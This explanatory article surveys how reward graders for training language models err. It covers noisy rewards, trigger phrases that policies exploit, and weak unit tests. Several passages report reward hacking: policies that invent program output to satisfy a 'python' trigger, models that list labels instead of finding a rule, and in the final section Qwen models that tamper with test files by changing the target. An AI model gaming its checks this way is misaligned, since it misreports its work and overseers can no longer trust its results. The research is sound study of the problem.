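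### Reward models return for general prompts

R1-Zero was hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions, none of which its reward measured. DeepSeek-AI therefore built DeepSeek-R1 in several stages, and tested the model after each one:

| Version | Last training stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
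| R1-Zero | Rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | A few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Rule-based rewards and a language reward | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Examples of reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Rule-based rewards and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are tests in which a language model judges responses to open-ended requests. The language reward in the third row is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. It slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

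The final stage added two learned reward models, for general prompts only. The first scored helpfulness, based only on the final answer that the user sees. To train it, DeepSeek-AI had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and no overall difference in length between winners and losers. The second model, trained on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the reasoning as well as the final answer.

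Each kind of reward mostly improved what it measured. Between Dev1 and Dev2, rule-based rewards added 15 points on AIME while the ArenaHard score fell by almost four. The final stage added about 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard, but fewer than two on AIME. DeepSeek-V3 had compared the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the ArenaHard gain may come from the policy learning what scores well with a judge given that prompt.

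### The case for a simple check

Rule-based checks need few computing resources. Unlike a reward model, DeepSeek-AI's checkers used no GPU memory. Running code against tests takes time, but the company overlapped it with other parts of training. A rule-based check also gives the same response the same score every time, except when it times out, so an engineer can reproduce and fix a mistake.

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong mathematical answers, so a policy has little to exploit. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the answers that these checkers accepted were correct. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, one checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

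Lambert and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of reward by adding a learned reward model's score to the correctness check on GSM8K. The policy did worse on GSM8K than with the check alone, and its average score across all tests became more erratic. The learned score, which can reward style or thoroughness that the check ignores, seems to have added mostly noise here.

### Where it stops working

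This good record is largely limited to mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, presumably because a scientific answer can take many more forms than a number. DeepSeek-AI avoided the problem by making its science questions multiple choice, which removes nearly all false negatives but makes lucky guesses common.

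On a question with four options, random guessing gives about four correct answers in a group of 16. A flawed shortcut that often leads to the right option is more harmful than these lucky guesses, which have no pattern for the policy to learn, because training will reinforce the shortcut. Gupta and Joshi describe a case from inductive logic in which models had to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels were correct. After training with verifiable rewards, models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

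Some tasks have no short answer to check. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. For writing, it relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and it called scaling up such training an open problem. Software engineering tasks did have tests, but these took so long to run that the company did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was barely better than DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks.

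### Graders in open models of 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks that are easy to verify, DeepSeek-AI still uses rule-based checkers and test cases. It also still trains with GRPO, using settings close to those of its earlier models. The reward now also includes a length penalty that varies across the model's three levels of reasoning effort.

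The bigger change is in how DeepSeek-AI grades tasks that are hard to verify. It has dropped the kind of reward model that it used for R1's general prompts. Instead, it writes rubrics for these tasks and has the policy itself judge responses against them. DeepSeek-AI trains the same network to write and evaluate responses, and reports that this takes only a small set of human annotations.

This arrangement deals with one of the company's two objections from 2025. When the judge and the policy are the same network, there is no separate reward model to retrain as the policy improves. It's less clear that the arrangement deals with the other objection, reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI describes the scoring as highly robust because the judge can draw on the policy's full reasoning ability, but gives no error rates. A model that judges its own work could also accept the mistakes it tends to make.

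DeepSeek mixed these rewards in one final stage for R1, but it now trains more than ten specialist models, each with prompts and rewards for its own field. It then trains a single model to imitate the specialists' word-by-word predictions. The final model therefore learns from the graders indirectly. If the mathematics specialist learned a bad habit from a grader, the final model could pick it up without receiving a score from that grader.

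Running tests has become a major engineering project. Slow tests had kept R1 from being trained on most software engineering tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a platform that manages hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once, where models can run commands and programs during training and evaluation. The final check may still be a simple pass or fail, but producing the output to be checked now takes substantial computing resources.

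Other Chinese developers seem to be moving in a similar direction on open-ended tasks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu's GLM-5, and in the 2025 reports on Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. GLM-5's criteria cover chat and role-play, and include creativity, coherence and consistency over a long dialogue, which string comparison can't measure. The survey warns that developers often document these practices only partly. It describes GLM-5's criteria as applying to training data, so it is unclear whether they also serve as a reward. The criteria also don't show how Zhipu grades mathematics or code.

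## Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

Auditing a checker shows how many of its verdicts are wrong, but not how those errors affect a model trained on them. Several research groups have tested this by taking tasks that a program can grade reliably, adding errors of a known kind and amount to the grades, and training models on the corrupted scores. They also kept the correct grades, so they could compare the score being optimized with the model's real accuracy. The results support the distinction between random and exploitable errors and show how much it can matter.

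### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a grader accepts a wrong response with probability a, its false positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability b, its false negative rate. Let c be the true correctness of a response, either 1 or 0. A wrong response then scores a on average, and a correct one scores 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

```
expected score = a + (1 − a − b) · c
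```

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score. The constant a appears in every response's expected score, so it cancels:

```
expected score − expected group mean = (1 − a − b) · (c − mean of c)
```

The last bracket is the signal a perfect grader would give. Random errors multiply it by J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. J equals the share of correct responses the grader accepts minus the share of wrong responses it accepts.

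With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7. Suppose two responses in a group of eight are correct. After subtracting the group mean, a perfect grader would give each correct response 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The faulty grader gives them 0.525 and −0.175 on average, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. With a = b = 0.5, J is zero: every response scores 0.5 on average, and the scores contain no information about correctness. If a and b add up to more than 1, J is negative and training favours wrong responses.

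This derivation assumes that, among responses of equal correctness, the grader's errors don't depend on what the response contains. A grader that accepts every wrong response containing a certain word breaks the assumption, even if only a tenth of wrong responses contain the word when training starts.

Dividing by the standard deviation complicates the picture. If errors only shrank the scores, the division would undo the shrinkage, but they also add spread. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses becomes J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy scores. For large groups and the same error rates, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this gives:

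| Correct responses | Gap with a perfect grader | Gap with errors | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 12.5% | 3.02 | 1.79 | 59% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.26 | 23% |

This grader's errors affect hard questions the most. When only 1% of responses are correct, it accepts about 12 wrong responses for every correct one it accepts.

Since σ is positive, the sign of J still determines the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues predict that random errors slow learning without changing the final accuracy when J is positive, and drive accuracy to zero when J is negative. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with different amounts of noise, and learning did reverse as J crossed zero. But some of the noisy runs ended with much lower accuracy than the run with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false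 negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with correct rewards. The prediction assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. With that penalty, the final accuracy depends on J.

### Flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested much heavier noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and flipped the rewards on a random share of the questions, so that every correct response to them scored 0 and every wrong one scored 1. With 40% of questions flipped, J is 0.2. The policy's MATH-500 score still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, the policy failed to learn.

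Llama-3.1-8B tolerated far less noise. Its training collapsed when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weaker reasoning ability, since Llama also did poorly with correct rewards.

The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are spread across responses. Plesner and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, found that flipping the rewards of whole groups at rates of up to 15% kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping those of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, expected errors on individual responses to do little harm, so they flipped the rewards for whole questions.

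The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the grader flips every grade, the responses still tie and the group has no effect. If the grader instead has an independent 10% chance of misgrading each response, there is a 57% chance that it accepts at least one, which then gets a large advantage. The effects of these errors average out over many groups, but a training run has a limited number of steps.

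### Random rewards that raised scores

Rulin Shao and colleagues raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points with random rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi's account of the dispute that followed. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. A grader that assigns scores at random has a J of zero, so training on its scores should not have improved the model. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

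Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which commonly limits changes to a token's probability to 20%. A token that starts at 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore restricts some random decreases in the probability of likely tokens, but not the increases. The policy drifts towards what it already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of computer code. Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation because they find the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal.

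Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math was trained on MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math had not been trained on, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This fits the weak result on AIME 2025, although that exam is also harder than MATH-500. Contamination doesn't explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers, though, so clipping could still play a part.

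Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, the strength of the model. They found gains from spurious rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen alone can't explain. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination seems to have the most direct evidence as an explanation for the MATH-500 result, but it may not be the only cause.

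Lv and colleagues also showed how much a model can improve without having its answers checked. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that", and penalized repetition. Its MATH-500 accuracy peaked at 70.21%, less than six points below the peak with correct rewards. Accuracy later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. A developer who looked only at the peak score could have wrongly concluded that the reward was a decent measure of mathematical correctness.

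A benchmark gain after training is therefore weak evidence that the grader works. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did, and that difference is the better measure of the grader's effect. A fair test needs a comparison run with random rewards, problems published after the model's training data, and a second model family. Many published results lack a second family, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Lv and colleagues' figure of 72.02% also warrants some caution because it comes from a related Qwen model on the same benchmark.

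### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, avoided memorised test questions by generating new sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run used a grader with one deliberate fault. The table shows the percentage of 500 new questions that the trained policies answered correctly on a single attempt:

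| Grader's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

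Before training, the Qwen model solved 20.6% of the questions and OLMo solved 16.2%. The "Certainly" fault therefore stopped the models from learning early on, while the "python" fault destroyed nearly all of their initial ability.

The two words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. Policies trained with the "Certainly" fault opened with that word and then did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every response contained it, the policy had little left to learn from. With "python", the policies wrote a short program and then made up the program's output. For the sum above, one policy gave −33.054 instead of 79.637, and the grader rewarded it.

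With 16 attempts per question, the "Certainly" policy based on Qwen solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, close to the 91.0% for the policy trained without faults. The "python" policy solved 4.0%.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They compute each response's true advantage, using the correct grader, and average it over the responses that contain the trigger. In a group of eight responses with two correct, each correct response has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The conditional advantage is then about +0.58 if the trigger appears in one correct response and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong responses.

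They tested the idea by training OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of responses before training. Four examples show the main outcomes:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
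| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The next two are associated with sound arithmetic, so training stalled without collapsing. "Let me verify" did no harm, although it was associated with wrong answers. It was fairly rare, and the policy probably learned to solve the problems before the phrase could spread. Once most responses are correct, a trigger phrase earns little extra reward.

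In another test, the "python" trigger was rewarded only some of the time. At a rate of 80%, the Qwen policy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100, though it didn't reach full accuracy. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that can't be the full explanation, because conditional advantage depends on true correctness, not on how often the trigger is rewarded. Expected reward partly explains the result. A wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the policy earns by trying to solve the sums once it gets most of them right. But at the start it solves only a fifth of them, so using the trigger should still earn more.

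### Why the initial error rate misleads

A grader with a lower initial error rate doesn't guarantee a better trained policy. Egashira and colleagues modified the grader that accepted nearby answers so that it accepted them only above the correct value, or only below it. The modified grader made fewer mistakes at first, but the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. Accepting near misses on only one side seems to teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

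The same fault can also ruin one policy without harming another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. Faults that are hard to trigger deliberately, such as accepting any response whose length is within a certain range, mostly only slowed learning.

False negatives did much less damage, even when they affected almost every response. When the grader rejected correct answers in English, only Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. The policies could recover because some correct responses still earned a reward. If a grader rejects every answer to a whole category of questions, training on that category teaches the policy nothing.

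Using a correct grader for one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half the steps. Even then, the responses usually still contained the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

The results held across repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But they come from one arithmetic task with artificial faults, and real graders can have several faults at once. Language-model judges have similar weaknesses that nobody planted, and policies have learned to exploit them.

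### When accepted errors take over

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse mathematically when a policy drifts towards errors that its grader accepts. They divide responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected errors, and assume that the grader never rejects a correct response. If p is the share of responses that the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, accuracy is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%. The training reward rises, but accuracy falls from 45% to 42%.

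Their model uses gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. The share of accepted errors, q, grows when:

```
(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0
```

s_G is the direction of parameter change that most rapidly raises the log-probability of correct responses, and s_H and s_N are the corresponding directions for accepted errors and rejected responses. The first term is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. For example, a policy might learn a style of programming that helps it solve problems but helps it pass weak tests with incorrect programs even more. The second term is never negative and grows with q if the directions stay the same. Growth in accepted errors can therefore be self-reinforcing, unless the first term is negative enough to offset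 the second.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from training records alone whether a grader is accepting errors. With the same grader, the prompts, responses, scores and updates would be identical whether every accepted response was correct or some were wrong. A person who checks the responses against the task adds new information, as does a second, more trusted grader. The oracle reward that Gupta and Joshi recommend must therefore come from a source other than the training grader. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the updates.

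### Scoring too high or too low

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares graders that err in opposite directions, using a task whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request described by ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy being trained explains the decision by citing the features that determined it. The program checks all 124,416 combinations of feature values to find every smallest set of features that settles the decision. It then scores the explanation for citing the right features and leaving out irrelevant ones.

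The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with this exact reward and with several faulty versions. The true score before training was 0.731. Where they ran a version twice, the table gives both results:

| Grader | Average error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
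| Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | Too high | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | Too low | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | Too low | 0.641 |
| Uses a set of rules with one missing | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |

With the second grader, the policy learned to pad its explanations, and by the end of training it cited about eight of the ten features. A list that long is bound to include enough features to determine the decision. In one run, the score from this grader on new requests was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

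In raw scores, heavy random noise did about as much damage as these lenient graders, but the two differed once Arunkumar and colleagues accounted for how often each grader ranked explanations wrongly. They calculated each grader's effective error by multiplying its selection error, the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, by the share of training steps in which the scores differed enough for the policy to learn from them. For the same effective error, graders that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage to the policy as those that scored too low. The grader with a missing rule gave scores that were far too low, but it did almost no damage because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

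The factor of 2.3 is uncertain because it comes from only 13 training runs, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.3. A second implementation gave 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the sufficiency check was at most 0.096 in the second implementation, compared with 0.218 in the first, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. The lenient and strict graders also differed in more than the direction of their errors. The lenient ones had patterns that the policy could exploit, whereas much of the error in the strict ones was random, so the direction may matter less than the factor suggests.

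Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to measure how often a grader ranks responses wrongly before training on it and, if they can't avoid a bias, to prefer a grader that scores too low. This preference makes most sense when a policy can find and repeat whatever a lenient grader accepts. The evidence on purely random errors is mixed. Rad and colleagues found that false positives were more harmful in programming, but random false negatives were more harmful in a study of GSM8K that Arunkumar and colleagues cite.

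## Unit tests as graders for code

Egashira and colleagues planted the faults in their graders, but unit tests, the usual graders for computer programs, have unintentional ones. A unit test runs code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. Programmers used unit tests to catch their own mistakes long before language models could write code, and developers now also use them to produce rewards.

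### Running a program to grade it

Two correct programs for the same task can have almost no text in common, so a grader learns little by comparing a program with a stored solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how closely programs from OpenAI's Codex model resembled reference solutions, and found that correct and incorrect programs often got similar scores. They graded the programs by running them instead. In outline, such a grader looks like this:

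```
def grade(response, tests):
    program = extract_code(response)
    if program is None:
        return 0.0
    for test in tests:
        run = run_in_sandbox(program, test.input,
                             seconds=5, memory_mb=512, network=False)
        if run.crashed or run.timed_out or run.output != test.expected:
            return 0.0
    return 1.0
```

The grader first separates the program from any explanation around it. It then runs the program on each test's input and compares the output with the expected one. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, although some graders return the share of tests passed.

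The second step needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. A generated program may delete files by mistake, and Codex was trained on public GitHub code, which is known to contain malicious software. Chen and colleagues used gVisor, which emulates the host machine's resources for the program, and added firewall rules that blocked nearly all network traffic. The time limit stops endless loops, and the memory limit keeps one program from slowing down the others. Both limits can cause false negatives, as time limits do in mathematical checkers.

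### From HumanEval to repository repairs

Chen and colleagues built this grader for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives a function's name, its inputs and a description, and writes the function's code. The researchers wrote every problem by hand because Codex's training data might have included solutions to published ones.

They reported results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If c of n samples pass, the estimate is:

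```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 10 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 41%. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The second figure counts any program that passes the tests as correct, so one wrong program that passes is enough to count a problem as solved.

Competition problems were a natural next step because they come with tests. APPS, a dataset that Chen and colleagues also used, has 5,000 problems for training and 5,000 for evaluation. Most require a complete program that reads an input and prints an answer. DeepSeek-AI later used tests on competition problems as part of DeepSeek-R1's reward.

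Unit tests can grade repairs to a software repository, a task close to a programmer's daily work. In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the model edits the files of a real software project to fix a reported bug or add a requested feature. The grader runs tests for the requested change, along with older tests that check whether the edit broke anything else. Datasets such as R2E-Gym use the same design for training, with the test result as the reward.

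### Three tests passed, a fourth failed

HumanEval's problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution contained a mistake that the benchmark's tests didn't catch. In shortened form, it amounts to this:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the body is correct. The second converts the sorted list back into a set, which doesn't preserve order. The first three inputs below come from HumanEval, and the fourth comes from a later, larger collection of tests:

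| Inputs | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The program passes the first three tests by luck. Standard Python keeps a small set in eight slots and places a whole number by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore come out in ascending order, but 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of 1. The number 8 appears in all three original tests, but never in both lists of the same test.

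A single failed test proves that a program is wrong, provided that the test itself is right. Passing shows only that the program works on the inputs tested. If a program gives wrong results on a fixed share of inputs, and the tests use inputs chosen at random, the chance that every test misses the fault is:

| Share of inputs with wrong results | 3 tests | 10 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
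| 10% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Testing unusual inputs, such as an empty list, works better than choosing inputs at random, but even a careful programmer can miss the case that the program gets wrong. Answer checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers, because a wrong answer passes only if it matches the one stored value. A wrong program passes if it agrees with the correct one on the handful of inputs tested. When unit tests err, they therefore tend to accept a wrong program, whereas mathematical checkers tend to reject a correct answer.

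### Eighty times as many tests

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how many wrong programs HumanEval had accepted. Their tool, EvalPlus, used ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs per problem and then altered them automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It ran the reference solution on each new input to get the expected output. To avoid unfair tests, the researchers wrote conditions that ruled out invalid inputs for 83 of the problems. By their count, EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1.

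Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models. The largest reductions, relative to each model's original score, were 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. With one program per problem, GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but overtook it on the new ones.

The new tests depended on correct reference solutions, but Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164. One solution for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because it combined "and" and "or" without the necessary brackets. None of the original tests had exposed that mistake. Tests generated from that solution would have rejected correct programs, so the team rewrote all the reference solutions before generating the tests.

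Running hundreds of tests on every response would make training expensive. Liu and colleagues found that an average of about 16 well-chosen tests per problem caught nearly as many wrong programs, with GPT-4 scoring 78.0%. The most useful tests were those that had caught wrong programs from other models. Tests chosen only to run every branch of the reference solution were much less effective, and GPT-4 scored 86.0% on them. A test can run a faulty line without using an input that reveals the fault.

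### Training on tests that let errors through

Weak tests clearly inflate benchmark scores. To find out how they affect a policy, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems with about three tests each. Five runs used those original tests for rewards, and five used the roughly 105 extra tests per problem that the EvalPlus project had generated. The two sets of runs were otherwise the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis before training.

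Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones. Zhang evaluated both sets of policies on 292 held-out problems, using extra tests. The policies trained on the stricter reward scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The weak tests had inflated the training score without measurably reducing the policies' ability.

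This result is much milder than the collapse that the "python" fault caused in the arithmetic experiments, probably because the faults in MBPP's tests had no common trigger. "Python" worked on every question, whereas a wrong program that passes one problem's three tests is of little use on the next. For one problem, Zhang found 55 wrong programs that the tests accepted, and no two were the same. The untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps with two other small models.

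The faulty rewards still affected individual updates. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the stricter tests, so all the positive reinforcement in those groups went to programs that were probably wrong.

Programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests were only probably wrong, because the extra tests contained errors too. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that 47.6% were incorrect. The others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or resource limits. Treating every disagreement between the two test suites as an error in the weaker one would have roughly doubled the error count.

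This result does not rule out harm from weak tests. Training improved the Qwen policies by less than three points with either reward, and the interval includes a loss of 0.7 points, which would be a sizeable part of that gain. The models were also small and the programs short. A stronger policy on a longer task may have more ways to satisfy a test without solving the problem.

### Checking the labels but not the rule

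A shortcut that works on every task is more dangerous. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) details the inductive-logic case, in which models listed labels instead of finding a rule. The checker resembles a unit test because it runs the response on a set of examples and compares the results.

Suppose that objects a and b are red, c and d are blue, and only a and b have a positive label. The task is to find a rule such as "An object is positive if it is red." A checker that tests only the labels would also give full marks to "An object is positive if it is a or b," which reproduces every label without explaining any of them. A model can write a rule like this for any set of examples without looking for a pattern.

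The researchers added a stricter second check that applies the same response to a logically equivalent version of the task, such as one with renamed objects. The rule about colour still works after a and b become p and q, but the list fails. In controlled training, the first check alone led policies to list examples, while the stricter check eliminated this behaviour. Gupta and Joshi report that the gap between the two rewards opened at about step 250 and reached 3.5 on a 10-point scale by step 500.

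Models already trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3, also used the shortcut, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral did not. This comparison is consistent with the training experiment, but it is weaker evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

In large software projects, tests often also reject correct code. Developers usually write them to check one particular repair, so the tests may depend on details that another correct repair would not share.

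In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of a widely used set of 500 repair tasks, which OpenAI had already screened to remove unfair ones. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests demanded specific implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

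One of OpenAI's examples comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so they fail if the repair uses another name. Another example comes from the algebra library SymPy. The original repair fixed three problems and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

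The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks and can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because a task with an unfair test is more likely to look difficult and end up in the audit. It amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. OpenAI later audited a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

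During training, an unfair test usually fails every response in the group, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. It does more harm when one response happens to use the expected function name, because training then favours that response over equally good repairs.

The same collections also contain tests that accept wrong repairs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) searched for such repairs with an automated attacker that could revise its attempts. The attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on at least 25.0% of the tasks from R2E-Gym, where the tests serve as a training reward. An ordinary policy would probably earn false rewards less often, at least early in training, because it would not be deliberately searching for them.

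There is little direct evidence on how much a policy for this kind of work would improve with better tests. The audit cites one project, Arctic-SWE, that reported gains after strengthening the tests in R2E-Gym and two other training sets. Zhang's experiment on short functions found almost no gain. The difference could come from the tasks, the size of the models or the severity of the faults in the original tests.

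### When the policy can change its tests

All of these errors arise even when the tests stay the same. A coding agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the tests, or anything else the grader relies on, and so get a reward without writing a working program. Developers of frontier models have reported this behaviour in their own training, but small models are easier to study.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple environment in which the policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example by making 24 from 3, 4 and 2. The policy receives one file with the problem and another with the tests, and it can change both. The training reward depends on whether the tests in the second file pass. A separate program checks the arithmetic against the original problem and supplies an oracle reward.

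Of eight models with up to 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO, six improved at the arithmetic and did not learn to tamper with the files. The other two, both Qwen models, learned to tamper with them. By the end of training, one of the two tampered in about 60% of its responses, usually by changing the target to a number it could reach.

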